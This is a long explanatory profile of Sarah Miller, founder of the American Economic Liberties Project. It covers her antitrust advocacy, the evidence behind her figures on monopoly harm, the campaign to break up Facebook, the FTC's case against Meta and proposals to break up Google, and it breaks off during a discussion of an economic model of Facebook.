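# Sarah Miller, founder of the American Economic Liberties Project: her career and public positions

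## Who Sarah Miller is and why she took up antitrust

Sarah Miller is an American advocate of stronger antitrust enforcement, the use of law against monopolies, collusion and mergers that reduce competition. She founded the American Economic Liberties Project (Economic Liberties for short), a Washington non-profit that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and was its executive director from its launch in February 2020 until March 2023. Nidhi Hegde now holds that post and Miller sits on the board, according to Economic Liberties' *Our Story*, although an older biography on the same site, *Sarah Miller*, still gives Miller her old title. She then worked for Lina Khan at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. She is now a senior advisor at the Center for Law and the Economy, part of Columbia Law School, according to the centre's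 *Sarah Miller*. A different Sarah Miller, an economist at the University of Michigan, studies health and guaranteed income.

### Career to 2016

Miller comes from Muskogee, Oklahoma, and graduated with honours from the University of Chicago. She was deputy economic policy director on Hillary Clinton's 2008 presidential campaign. When Clinton left the race, John Podesta hired her at the Center for American Progress, the progressive think tank he then led. From 2010 to 2012 she advised the Treasury's leadership. She later helped launch and lead the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which opened in 2013 to research inequality. She was also policy director for Martin O'Malley, the former governor of Maryland, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination from May 2015 to February 2016.

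Miller worked at the Treasury while it was managing the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. In her view, the department shored up the big banks but failed to help homeowners. She told the New York Times in 2020 that she was "confused" and "dissatisfied" there, and that she did not share many of the values of the people in charge. The Irish Times reprinted the profile as *Washington lobbyist leading the push to break up corporate monopolies*.

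By her own account, Miller was still trying to work out one night in 2015 why inequality had risen during the recovery. Remembering recent news about mergers, she typed "monopolies in America" into Google. She found a small school of writers who blamed inequality on corporate concentration, meaning markets in which a few firms make most of the sales, and who thought an older approach to antitrust could help. She contacted one of them, Barry Lynn, a former reporter who ran a programme at the think tank New America, and in 2017 she joined his team as it became the independent Open Markets Institute. Her account fits what she wrote in *End Monopoly Power* (2020), an essay for the magazine *Democracy*, that in six years as an economic policy aide she had never come across the word "monopoly".

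### Antitrust law and the consumer welfare standard

Most US antitrust law is based on two statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, such as rivals fixing a price, and attempts to monopolise a market. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Neither prohibits a firm from being large, or even from holding a monopoly it won by selling a better product. Judges therefore need a way to tell harmful practices from ordinary hard competition, which also hurts rivals.

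Since about 1980 they have mostly used the consumer welfare standard. Erik Hovenkamp, a Cornell law professor who defends it, sets out the definition in *Economics or Populism?* (2026). A court asks whether a practice leaves consumers in the market better or worse off, and measures each buyer's gain like this:

consumer surplus = valuation − price

The valuation is the most the buyer would pay. Someone who would pay $15 for a glass of wine and gets it for $10 has a surplus of $5, and consumer welfare is the sum of these surpluses over all buyers. Better quality raises the valuation, so the definition covers quality as well as price. But Hovenkamp expects the effect on price or output to decide most actual cases.

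That causes trouble when a service is free. Suppose a user values a free social network at $10 a month. The network buys its only serious rival, then collects more personal data and shows more advertising, because its users have nowhere else to go. The user now values it at $6. Anyone watching only prices sees no harm, because the price is still zero, but the user has lost $4 a month in value. Miller had this sort of harm in mind when, while deputy director of Open Markets, she wrote a Daily Beast opinion piece attacking Facebook as a monopoly whose business was the surveillance and manipulation of its users.

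Hovenkamp could fairly answer that his formula counts the lost $4. The example shows a problem with how officials often measure the standard, but not with its definition. The anti-monopoly movement, the loose group of advocates, scholars and officials that Miller had joined, has a more fundamental objection. Lynn and Carty (2017), in *To Address Inequality, Let's Take on Monopolies*, wrote that Americans once used antitrust law to protect democratic institutions from concentrated power, until scholars of the right and left narrowed its purpose in the early 1980s to efficiency and consumer welfare. Consumer surplus doesn't measure a company's power over politicians or over the small firms that depend on it. Miller called the standard "ahistorical and astonishingly stupid" in her 2020 essay.

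The two sides do disagree about political power. Hovenkamp thinks antitrust is the wrong tool for dealing with it, because lobbying and campaign contributions are far removed from the commercial practices that antitrust cases examine, and because small firms can pool their influence through trade associations anyway. He would rather regulate political spending directly. He also warns that attacking firms for their size alone would deprive the public of the lower prices and better products that made most big firms big.

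### The argument of "End Monopoly Power"

Miller published the essay in July 2020, five months after founding Economic Liberties. She began with progressives' debate about wealth inequality. Most of them agreed it was a problem, and most of their proposals taxed the very rich to pay for social programmes. Miller called such policies just and essential, but she had seldom heard anyone ask how men like Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg became so rich.

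Miller argued that the surest way to an enormous fortune in America is to gain monopoly power, which lets a company extract wealth from workers, customers, smaller businesses and the government. She based this on billionaires' own statements. Warren Buffett has described looking for businesses with a wide moat around them, and Jeff Bezos has said that stronger market leadership makes Amazon's economic model more powerful. Her examples outside technology included syringes, tax filing, candy, and cheerleading, in which one company controls both the equipment and the national association.

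If Miller is right, redistribution alone cannot keep up. She compares taxing fortunes while leaving monopolies in place to bailing out a boat without plugging the hole. Monopoly wealth also buys political influence, which she says makes monopolies harder to curb.

Miller's proposals went beyond antitrust. She wanted new laws, more aggressive enforcement and more rule-making by the FTC, and she wanted tax policy, financial regulation, government purchasing and trade agreements to serve the same purpose. She also wanted stronger bargaining power for labour, much larger social programmes, and public options in fields such as drug manufacturing. She wanted to change government itself because she thought forty years of corporate influence had built a bias towards bigness into bodies such as the Federal Reserve and the Small Business Administration.

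The weak step in Miller's argument is inferring the source of billionaires' money from their words. Buffett's talk of a moat shows that investors value protection from competition, but not how much of Amazon's value comes from that protection and how much from a service people like, which is how Hovenkamp explains most large firms. Miller needed numbers to show how much monopoly costs everyone else, and she gave two.

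### Where the two figures come from

Miller wrote that concentration makes the average family $5,000 poorer every year through lost wages and higher prices, and that the average worker would earn $10,000 more if the government had kept markets as competitive as they were in 1980. She didn't name the study behind either figure. *Confronting America's Concentration Crisis*, which the American Economic Liberties Project subtitled a "ledger of harms", does name sources for similar figures.

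The $5,000 figure comes from Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University who argued in his 2019 book *The Great Reversal* that American markets have grown less competitive while European ones have improved. He calculated that a return to healthy competition would raise the median household's real disposable income by about $5,000, as reported in ProMarket's *The Lack of Competition Has Deprived American Workers of $1.25 Trillion*. Real disposable income reflects both pay and prices, so Miller reported his finding fairly, except that she referred to the average family instead of the median household. His baseline is 2000. In *The U.S. Only Pretends to Have Free Markets*, he estimated that a typical household's purchases in 2018 cost 5 to 10 percent more, or at least $300 a month, than they would have if competition had stayed as healthy as in 2000. In *Causes, Consequences, and Policy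 Responses to Market Concentration*, Philippon (2019) put the income lost by American labour between 2000 and 2019 at more than $1 trillion.

Economists and policy analysts dispute all this. Jan Eeckhout praised the book as a remarkable piece of research in his review, *The Great Reversal by Thomas Philippon* (2020), but he was a friendly reviewer, since his own work also finds rising market power. President Biden used the $5,000 figure in his 2021 executive order on competition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called that claim flatly wrong in *The Great Revealing* (2023). It also accused Philippon of defining markets badly, a serious charge because measured concentration depends on how the analyst defines the market. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Philippon acknowledged a rival explanation of the same trends, the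 decline of unions. His $5,000 figure is best read as one serious economist's estimate, because it compares the real economy with a hypothetical one.

The basis for the $10,000 figure is less clear. Miller attributed it to "a University of Chicago economist" and a comparison with 1980. The American Economic Liberties Project attributed it to a 2018 article in the *Harvard Law Review* and made a different claim, that median annual pay, then $33,000, would be more than $10,000 higher if employers were less concentrated.

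Her description fits Simcha Barkai, whose work appears separately in the ledger under "University of Chicago, 2016". Barkai measured what American firms spend on workers and on capital, and found that both had shrunk as a share of output while profits had grown. In a Chicago Booth video, he estimated that restoring the competition of thirty years earlier would raise output by about 10 percent and wages by "up to 20 percent". A 20 percent raise would be $10,000 for someone earning $50,000, close to the average American wage in those years, and $6,600 for the ledger's median worker, who earned $33,000.

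The *Harvard Law Review* article is by Naidu, Posner and Weyl (2018), in *Antitrust Remedies for Labor Market Power*, and it measures something else. Its subject is monopsony, the power of employers to pay workers less than the revenue they bring in. How much less depends on how readily workers leave when pay falls. If a 1 percent pay cut costs a firm *e* percent of its workforce in the long run, then in the standard model

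wage = revenue the worker brings in × *e* / (1 + *e*)

When *e* is 3, a worker who brings in $50,000 earns $37,500, a quarter less. When *e* is 100, that worker earns about $49,500. Naidu and colleagues reviewed studies with estimates of *e* from 0.1 to 4.2, and they called their model "stylized and simplified". Undoing a 25 percent markdown raises pay of $33,000 to $44,000, which is probably where the ledger's "more than $10,000" comes from.

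But the comparison there is with perfect competition, which the United States did not have in 1980 or at any other time. Concentration is also only one source of the markdown. Others are the difficulty of searching for a new job and the differences between jobs that make them poor substitutes. Two of the three authors, Naidu and Posner, later argued in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law* (2021) that much of employers' power exists without excessive concentration, so antitrust can be only part of the remedy. It is also not settled whether employer concentration has risen. The 2018 article cites one study that found an increase since the late 1970s and another that found no such trend.

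Miller seems to have combined Barkai's comparison with the ledger's dollar amount. Her sentence is defensible as an upper limit for a worker on average pay, but she presented it as a finding. The movement had made a worse mistake in 2017, when Lynn and Carty wrote that a University of Chicago study had found wages would be $14,000 higher with the competition of thirty years earlier. In Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, $14,000 is the rise in *profits* per employee, and the ledger lists it correctly.

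Critics have also disputed wage losses of about this size. ITIF's *Monopolies Are Not Taking a Fifth of Your Wages* (2022) calculates that a 20 percent raise paid for out of profits would cut Americans' income from assets from 14 percent of personal income to 2 percent, which it calls completely unrealistic. The check is useful but assumes that all the extra pay comes out of profits, whereas Barkai's 20 percent comes with a larger economy. The Biden White House (2022) gave a lower estimate, that employers' market power in general holds wages at least 15 percent below their competitive level. On pay of $33,000, that is a loss of roughly $5,800 a year. There is good evidence that employers hold pay down, but only thin evidence that concentration since 1980 costs each worker $10,000.

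### Crane, Rahman and her replies

Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made the general version of this complaint in the 2020 profile carried by The Irish Times. He thought the claim that competition was declining across the board for lack of antitrust enforcement was "overstated". He added that breaking up existing companies was a poor place to start and not very feasible legally.

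Miller disagreed, citing meat processing, media, plagiarism-detection software, baby formula and pacemakers. She said companies have rolled up and monopolised markets everywhere you look. Her examples counter the claim that the problem is confined to a few industries, and Barkai's finding that the four largest firms gained share in about 70 percent of industries supports her. They answer Crane's other points less well. A market can be concentrated because its leading firms are better or cheaper, an explanation that a Chicago Booth article on antitrust attributes to David Autor and colleagues, who call such companies "superstar firms". Each market's history would have to be studied to show that lax enforcement is to blame. Miller also did not address the legal difficulty of break-ups in her reply.

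K. Sabeel Rahman, then president of the progressive think tank Demos, criticised the movement from the left, saying it needed a much better account of how corporate power connects to racial equity and racial justice. Miller agreed, and said her new organisation would talk to groups that approach the subject through civil rights. In an essay a few months later, she argued that monopoly falls hardest on marginalised communities, and called for capital for those that had been shut out of it. She cited no study for the first claim. The American Economic Liberties Project offered some evidence in its ledger, including a 12 percent fall in the number of Black employers per head between 1997 and 2014, but that decline could have several causes, and the figure alone doesn't show how much concentration contributed.

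## The campaign to break up Facebook, 2017 to 2019

### The break with New America

In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service over rivals. Barry Lynn's Open Markets team, then a programme of New America, applauded the fine in a press release of about 150 words. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of its parent company Alphabet, had given New America $21 million over the years, according to The Intercept (2017). On 29 June Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, told Lynn that his programme would have to leave.

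Miller later wrote that New America withdrew job offers to her and Lina Khan within hours of Lynn's public criticism of Google. Khan had recently published a widely read law review article on Amazon. Slaughter did not mention the offers in her public statement, so the timing is based on Miller's account alone.

Miller also spoke to reporters for the team. According to Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), she said Schmidt had threatened to withdraw his funding from the whole institution unless Lynn's group left. Her knowledge was third-hand, since Schmidt had supposedly told Slaughter, who told Lynn. A Google spokesperson denied that Schmidt had made such a threat or had any part in the decision, and said Google's funding for 2017 was unchanged.

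In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". She complained that Lynn had repeatedly refused to follow New America's standards of openness and collegiality, and said she had spent two months trying to turn Open Markets into an independent organisation on good terms. She dismissed Lynn on 30 August, the day the New York Times published the story. A week later she added that he had misled her directly, as reported in The Register's *A furious think-tank boss, Google, and an academic 'fired'* (2017).

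The emails that New America and The Intercept published don't settle the matter. In 2016, before an Open Markets conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked monopolies, Slaughter told Lynn that he was endangering other people's funding and mentioned that she was trying to expand the relationship with Google. In 2017 she wrote to him that Google's response had nothing to do with her decision. The emails show that she was thinking about Google's reaction, at least in 2016, but they contain no ultimatum.

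The team regrouped that autumn as the Open Markets Institute, with Miller as deputy director.

### From a merger ban to a break-up

The new institute's early demands on Facebook were fairly modest. In a letter of 31 October 2017, reproduced in Citizens Against Monopoly's *Take Action* (2017), Lynn, Khan and four colleagues asked the FTC to review Facebook's dominance and to presume against any further acquisitions until the review was finished. Miller did not sign the letter. Its argument relied on network effects. Each person who joins a social network makes it more useful to everyone else on it, so a rival with a better product but few users struggles to attract more. The signatories wrote that Facebook could also spot rivals early, because its Onavo app showed it which other apps people were using, and could then copy or buy the promising ones.

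In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. Only about 270,000 people had taken the quiz that collected the data, but the quiz also exposed their friends' data. The Open Markets Institute responded with nine demands in *Fines for Facebook Aren't Enough*, including a ban on all acquisitions by Facebook for at least five years.

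Miller said the scandal was "animating groups that we'd never seen have any sort of shared mission". On 21 May 2018 eight of them launched Freedom from Facebook. Common Dreams (2018) listed the founders as Open Markets, Citizens Against Monopoly, the Content Creators Coalition, Demand Progress, Jewish Voice for Peace, MoveOn, MPower Change and SumOfUs. The coalition was somewhat less broad than it looked, because Citizens Against Monopoly was closely tied to Open Markets. The Citizens Against Monopoly website carried Open Markets' petitions, and Wccftech's *Can FTC Break up Facebook?* quoted Miller as the group's director. The Communications Workers of America, a union with 700,000 members, joined in July. By November Democracy for America, Public Citizen and RootsAction had also joined, making twelve members.

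Fortune (2018) called Miller the coalition's director, and other outlets called her its spokeswoman. By July 2020 she and David Segal were its co-chairs, and they issued statements under the longer name Freedom From Facebook & Google (e.g. Segal and Miller, 2020).

The coalition wanted the FTC to make WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger independent of Facebook, to require interoperability so that users of competing networks could reach one another, and to impose strong privacy rules. The five-year ban on acquisitions was Open Markets' own demand, not the coalition's. Open Markets repeated it in 2019, when the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes also called for a break-up. The table compares both sets of demands with what the FTC asked a court for in December 2020.

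| | Open Markets, March 2018 | Freedom from Facebook, 2018 | FTC lawsuit, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses to separate | Instagram, WhatsApp, the advertising network | Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Future acquisitions | None for at least five years | No demand | Prior notice and approval |
| Access for other services | Open and transparent standards | Interoperability standards | No anticompetitive conditions on software developers |
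| Privacy | Strict rules, perhaps on the European model | Strong rules | Not in the announced relief |

Interoperability mattered because of network effects. If the FTC had only separated Instagram from Facebook, users might have drifted back to whichever network was larger. Requiring the two to connect would have let people leave Facebook and still reach friends who stayed. But connecting networks also sends personal data between companies, and Cambridge Analytica had got its data through an outside app. The coalition therefore needed privacy rules good enough to make interoperability safe.

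Facebook argued that it had plenty of competition. A spokesperson said the average person used eight different apps to communicate, according to Engadget's *Progressive groups want FTC to split Facebook into multiple companies* (2018). The coalition claimed that Facebook and its subsidiaries had more than three-quarters of mobile social networking traffic in the United States. The FTC's case was later decided on the question of which apps belong in that market.

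### Money and methods

David Magerman, a former executive of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, provided the campaign's first funding, giving $425,000 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2018) that Facebook had too much power over how the world communicates. Miller confirmed that he was a funder "among others", but the published interview does not name the others.

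The coalition opened with a six-figure advertising campaign. The Irish Times reported that the coalition bought an advertisement in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's campus newspaper when Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, gave the 2018 commencement speech there. That July, as the Facebook executive Monika Bickert began her remarks to the House Judiciary Committee, at least four protesters held up pictures of Sandberg and Mark Zuckerberg as a two-headed octopus and then walked out. Business Insider's *Meet the campaigners who say they will stop at nothing* described the protest as the group's latest stunt.

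Miller called breaking up Facebook "a question of political will" in Fox News' *Group calls for Facebook to be broken up* and said the campaign was creating that will. The coalition also sent the FTC a written comment in August 2018 and a legal complaint on 15 November.

Freedom From Facebook (2018) published the complaint after a breach in which attackers stole the digital keys to users' accounts. The coalition argued that Facebook had broken a 2011 privacy settlement with the FTC, and asked for the maximum penalty of $41,484 per user per day, for 50 million users over nearly 430 days. It described the total as "trillions of dollars", but the sum comes to about $890 trillion, some 2,200 times Facebook's market value at the time. The coalition also noted in the complaint that Facebook had since cut its estimate of affected accounts to 30 million.

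Other parts of the complaint were more serious. The coalition asked for a Section 6(b) study, in which the FTC orders companies to hand over information without accusing them of breaking the law. It wanted the study to examine how the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases had affected competition, and whether Facebook had become too large and complex for anyone to govern. That may be true, but being too large and complex to govern is not an offence under US antitrust law.

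In January 2019, Open Markets and eight other groups wrote to the FTC again, asking for steep fines and a break-up of Facebook (Newcomb, 2019, *Privacy-Minded Advocacy Groups Urge FTC to Regulate*). That July, the FTC settled the privacy case for $5 billion without breaking up the company. In *Open Markets Denounces Ineffective $5 Billion FTC Settlement With Facebook*, the Open Markets Institute called on Congress to investigate the agency.

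### The consulting firm and George Soros

On 14 November 2018, the day before the coalition filed its complaint, the New York Times reported that Definers, a Republican-oriented consulting firm hired by Facebook, had worked to discredit the company's critics. Definers had circulated research suggesting that George Soros, a billionaire who funds many liberal causes, was paying for Freedom from Facebook.

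Magerman came forward the next day as the initial donor, and none of the coverage showed Soros giving the coalition money. Miller acknowledged other donors, but there was no public list of them, so an indirect connection to Soros remains possible, particularly through the twelve member groups, which raised their own funds. It was up to Definers, which had suggested the connection, to provide evidence for it.

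Facebook ended its relationship with Definers after the story appeared. According to Primack (2018), reports emerged at the end of the month that Sandberg herself had requested information on Soros after he criticised the company at Davos.

Miller told Heath (2018), a reporter for the news network Cheddar, that she was not completely surprised, because she thought Facebook "a pretty ruthless company", but that she was surprised "they were actually bad at being bad". She argued for breaking up Facebook, comparing this to the government's break-up of AT&T in the 1980s, and predicted that the company would face serious lawmakers when the new House met in January.

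### The FTC sues

In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook for illegally maintaining a monopoly, and state attorneys general filed a separate case. Miller had left Open Markets by then and was running Economic Liberties, which had published its own plan for Facebook and Google.

There is little evidence that the coalition influenced the FTC's decision. The most direct claim that it did comes from the Open Markets Institute, which said it was happy to see that law enforcers "have embraced our thinking". The institute was part of the campaign and had an interest in claiming influence. Both the coalition and the FTC wanted Instagram and WhatsApp separated from Facebook, but those were Facebook's two best-known purchases, and anyone who thought it had bought up its rivals would have named them.

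The legal theories also differed. The coalition's 2018 complaint was mostly about privacy, security and size, and treated the acquisitions as a subject for study. The FTC sued over the acquisitions, arguing that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove threats. It also alleged that Facebook had imposed anticompetitive conditions on software developers. The FTC's case was closer to the letter Khan and Lynn signed in 2017 than to anything the coalition filed. Khan did not become the FTC's chair until June 2021, so she did not make the decision to sue either. The coalition probably helped make a break-up a respectable demand in Washington, but so did the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Hughes's essay and a long House investigation, and no public evidence shows how much each contributed.

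### The ruling for Meta

Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. That year Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint because the agency had barely supported its claim of a monopoly. He allowed a revised version to proceed in 2022, held a trial of more than six weeks in spring 2025, and ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*).

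To win, the FTC had to prove that Meta held monopoly power in some market and that it kept that power by means other than competing on the merits. Boasberg decided only the first question in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

He first considered timing. The statute that lets the FTC seek an injunction covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so he required proof that Meta had a monopoly now. Showing that it had one when it bought Instagram was not enough.

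The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for sharing with friends and family, and included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the small network MeWe. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg agreed with Meta, largely because people no longer use Meta's apps mainly to see their friends' posts. Looking at content from friends takes up 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spend on Instagram. They spend most of the rest on videos from strangers, which an algorithm recommends much as TikTok's does.

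Boasberg also looked at what people do when an app becomes unavailable. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, users moved to other apps and spent the largest share of their freed-up time on Facebook, according to Tech Policy Press. Boasberg drew similar conclusions from outages at Meta and YouTube and from India's ban on TikTok. When TikTok and YouTube are counted in the market, Meta's share falls below the level of a monopoly.

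The FTC objected that such switching can mislead. A monopolist raises its price, or lets its product get worse, until customers are about to leave, so they may switch to substitutes they would not choose in a competitive market. Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about the wrapping material. The objection is good in principle, but it requires evidence that Meta had made its apps worse, and Boasberg found that they had improved.

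That finding also defeated the FTC's attempt to show harm from a free product. The agency argued that more advertising amounted to a price increase. Boasberg found that users do dislike advertisements, but only slightly. In a Facebook experiment, people who saw none spent just 7 percent more time on the site. In Europe, Meta offers versions without advertisements from €5.99 a month, and fewer than 0.01 percent of users have subscribed. This evidence weakens part of Miller's case against Facebook, though it measures annoyance with advertising better than loss of privacy, which users may not notice.

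The ruling leaves her claim about 2018 undecided, because Boasberg made no finding on whether Facebook was a monopoly then. TikTok had only just reached the United States that year. He also did not decide whether the Instagram purchase was anticompetitive, and he set WhatsApp aside because both parties agreed it was outside the relevant market. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Judge Boasberg's Meta Decision Highlights a Judiciary Unwilling to Enforce the Law*, Nidhi Hegde, Miller's successor there, accused him of "pretending that TikTok's rise wipes away over a decade of illegal conduct." Boasberg's answer, in effect, was that Congress had not given the FTC power to seek an injunction over past violations. Hegde also called on Congress to break up the large technology companies itself.

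The FTC appealed in 2026. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Appeal in Meta Case Should Serve to Uphold Antitrust Law*, research director Matt Stoller feared that the Trump administration would use the appeal to extract concessions from Meta. In August Meta defended the ruling, again pointing to how few friends' posts its users see, and the US Chamber of Commerce supported it, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. On 6 October the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Even if the FTC wins the appeal, a break-up would probably be years away, because a court would still have to decide whether the purchases were illegal and what to do about them.

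## Founding and leading the American Economic Liberties Project, 2020 to 2023

### Why Miller started a separate group

Miller left Open Markets at the beginning of 2020, after three years. Elizabeth Warren was running for president on a promise to break up the big technology companies, and the Trump administration was investigating four of them. Miller thought advocates had succeeded in getting attention and now had to write "regulatory and policy responses to specific problems, specific markets, specific corporate actors", as she put it in the profile carried by The Irish Times.

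Miller seems to have left the Open Markets Institute on good terms. In the institute's *Open Markets Congratulates American Economic Liberties Project on Its Launch*, Lynn said it had supported the new group's development, and that the group would run "tough campaigns against powerful corporations". He saw the group as an outgrowth of the public outreach Miller had done for him, including the Facebook campaign. Open Markets was best known for journalism and research. Economic Liberties published research too, but Miller and her colleagues also hoped to organise small businesses that big companies had harmed, and to help staff a Democratic administration if one took office.

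### Staff and money

Shortly before the launch, Miller met about half a dozen colleagues in a rented conference room a block from the Treasury, where she had once worked. They discussed how the coronavirus would strain medical supplies from China, what to say about proposed federal merger guidelines, and graphics showing that a few conglomerates often own rival brands of the same product. Matt Stoller, a writer on monopoly and longtime Open Markets fellow, had come with her.

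Nine more people joined in May, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Launches New Website and Welcomes Nine New Members* (2020). Three of them worked in communications. Pat Garofalo, a journalist and policy writer, took charge of state and local policy. Maureen Tkacik, who had written a magazine cover story on the Boeing 737 Max, became a senior fellow, as did Denise Hearn, co-author of *The Myth of Capitalism*. Lori Wallach, a veteran campaigner on trade agreements, joined the steering committee.

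Miller aimed to spend $3 million in the first year. By April 2021 she had more than a dozen staff and a budget of around $2 million, according to Blue Tent's *Sarah Miller on Battling Tech Monopolies* (2021), so the group was probably growing more slowly than she had hoped. She told Blue Tent that a fair amount of the money came from foundations funded by technology founders, including Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Chris Hughes of Facebook.

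This funding is a little awkward for Miller, who had accused Google's chairman of using donations to silence critics. Hughes had publicly called for Facebook's break-up, so his money gave Miller no obvious reason to go easy on the company. Omidyar's donation is more open to suspicion, because eBay competes with Amazon and could gain from action against it. A donor's possible motive is a good reason to disclose the donation, as Miller did, but it doesn't show that the donor shaped her positions.

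Laleh Ispahani joined the board in May 2020. She was managing director of Open Society-U.S., part of the network of foundations that George Soros created. Her appointment doesn't vindicate the consultants who linked Soros to Freedom from Facebook in 2018, because that was a different organisation.

### The plan for Facebook and Google

In April 2020 the American Economic Liberties Project published *Addressing Facebook and Google's Harms Through a Regulated Competition Approach* (2020), in which Miller, Stoller and Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed "regulated competition". They wanted the government to break up Facebook and Google and then regulate the resulting markets.

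They described Facebook and Google as communications networks that sell advertising. In their view, regulation is appropriate when a network is large enough to serve as infrastructure for a community and people have fewer than three reasonable alternatives for getting or sharing "unique and critical" information. They argued that disinformation, surveillance, compulsive use and the decline of local newspapers arose because the companies faced too little competition and earned more the longer users stayed.

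As the first step in their programme, they wanted the FTC to use its Section 6(b) power to find out what fees the companies take in automated advertising sales, how they use personal and business data, and what their contracts require. They pointed out that earlier FTC inquiries had led to major laws, including the Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 and the Securities Act of 1933.

The break-up would come next, and Google is the clearest example. When someone types a street address into Google, the search engine sends the query to Google Maps because the same company owns both. If Maps were independent, the search company could choose whichever map service offered the best terms. Miller and her co-authors called this approach separation by function, and would also have applied it to Android and YouTube.

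The plan would also have divided search itself. Search engines send software across the web to read pages and build an index, which they use to answer queries. One company would own Google's index, another would run the Google.com page, and a third would supply the advertisements. New search engines could then license the index instead of building their own, and compete on privacy, layout or better ranking. As a precedent, Google had supplied the search technology behind Yahoo as recently as 2002.

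The paper argued that separating Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would make them compete directly over privacy and the number of advertisements, because they already offered overlapping services. It listed fifteen new companies in all, eleven of them from Google.

They didn't think this would be enough, because Google's search engine or Facebook's social network, they wrote, would be too powerful even on its own. They therefore wanted interoperability like that of phone networks, which lets a Verizon customer call an AT&T customer. They also wanted rivals to have access to essential data, such as the data behind Google's maps, on fair and equal terms, and they wanted to ban certain practices outright, including Google's payments to Apple to be the default search engine on its Safari browser.

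Their proposals on advertising went furthest. They wanted to eventually ban communications networks from selling advertising, which would push the companies towards subscriptions. They thought an immediate ban would be too disruptive, so they suggested first banning most targeting based on personal data. An advertiser could still place a running-shoe advertisement beside an article about marathons, but couldn't aim it at people whose browsing history suggested that they run. They also proposed that large networks that profited from advertising lose their legal immunity for what users post.

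### Why not regulate without a break-up?

Miller and her co-authors expected that regulating Google without breaking it up would end in regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. They argued that Google knows far more about its business than any regulator does, so the government must break up the company's power before it can regulate successfully. They also thought privacy law alone would fail, because a company that earns money from surveillance has an incentive to find ways around the rules.

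I would expect a simpler company to be easier to watch, but the argument proves less than they wanted.

An independent search company would still know more about search than its regulator. The company that owned the web index would also be a monopoly, and an agency or court would have to decide what licence fee is fair. According to the paper itself, regulators would oversee dominant companies after the break-up as well as before it.

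### Herbert Hovenkamp's objections

Herbert Hovenkamp of the University of Pennsylvania made the fullest legal case against such break-ups in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021). Erik Hovenkamp, who defends the consumer welfare standard, is a different person.

He asks readers to imagine a manufacturer that makes 80 percent of the world's toasters and 75 percent of its blenders. If a court makes it sell the blender business, one company will have 80 percent of toasters and another will have 75 percent of blenders. This won't increase competition, because toasters and blenders never competed. Similarly, separating search and maps would leave Google's share of searches unchanged.

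Miller and her co-authors could reply that they wanted to stop the search engine from favouring Google's other products, so that rival map services, for instance, would have a fairer chance. Hovenkamp answers that a court can ban the favouritism directly. After a 2018 European decision, for example, people setting up a new Android phone in Europe could choose from a menu of search engines. He also notes that a new owner of Google Search might keep paying Apple for default placement. The 2020 plan would have banned such payments, but selling Google Search would add little if the ban already solved that problem.

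A court that orders Google to treat rival map services fairly has to keep checking that it does. A break-up avoids this because an independent search company has no map service to favour. Hovenkamp accepts that orders forcing a company to deal with rivals can turn a court into a regulator. He is also more open to undoing acquisitions, especially when the acquired business still runs separately, as Instagram and WhatsApp did. He considers Android a harder case because Google bought it in 2005 as a tiny, struggling firm and did most of the development afterwards.

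One of Hovenkamp's alternatives would change who runs a platform without dividing it. He suggests that a court could give a board that included independent sellers control of Amazon's important commercial decisions. US law rarely stops a single company from favouring its own products, but it is much stricter about agreements among competitors. If the board discriminated against other sellers, they could challenge its decision as such an agreement. His model is a 1912 case in which the Supreme Court made the railroads that controlled the crossings at St. Louis open them to rivals on equal terms. A board of rival sellers might also fix prices, and Hovenkamp relies on a large and varied membership, and on antitrust law, to prevent that.

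His other alternative is close to what Miller wanted. He favours interoperability and would have search engines pool their user data in a database open to all of them. They disagree mainly over whether the government must also break up the company, and over what antitrust is for. Hovenkamp judges a remedy by its effect on output, price, quality and innovation. Miller and her co-authors also wanted to protect journalism and elections, but Hovenkamp would leave those goals to other laws unless competition suffers too.

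### A model of Facebook

Benzell and Chang (2023), in *Evaluating Antitrust Remedies for Platform Monopolies*, tried to put numbers on the choice. They used a model that Seth Benzell had built with the economist Avinash Collis, which adds up Facebook's value to Americans like this:

social welfare = users' surplus + after-tax profit + tax revenue + value to Facebook of having many users

To estimate the users' surplus, the researchers surveyed more than 57,000 people online. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for $5, $10, $15 or $20, varying the amount between people. They also asked how much money people would accept to lose contact with friends of a particular age and sex, and how much they would pay to avoid advertisements. They used the answers to estimate how much each of twelve demographic groups valued Facebook and one another.

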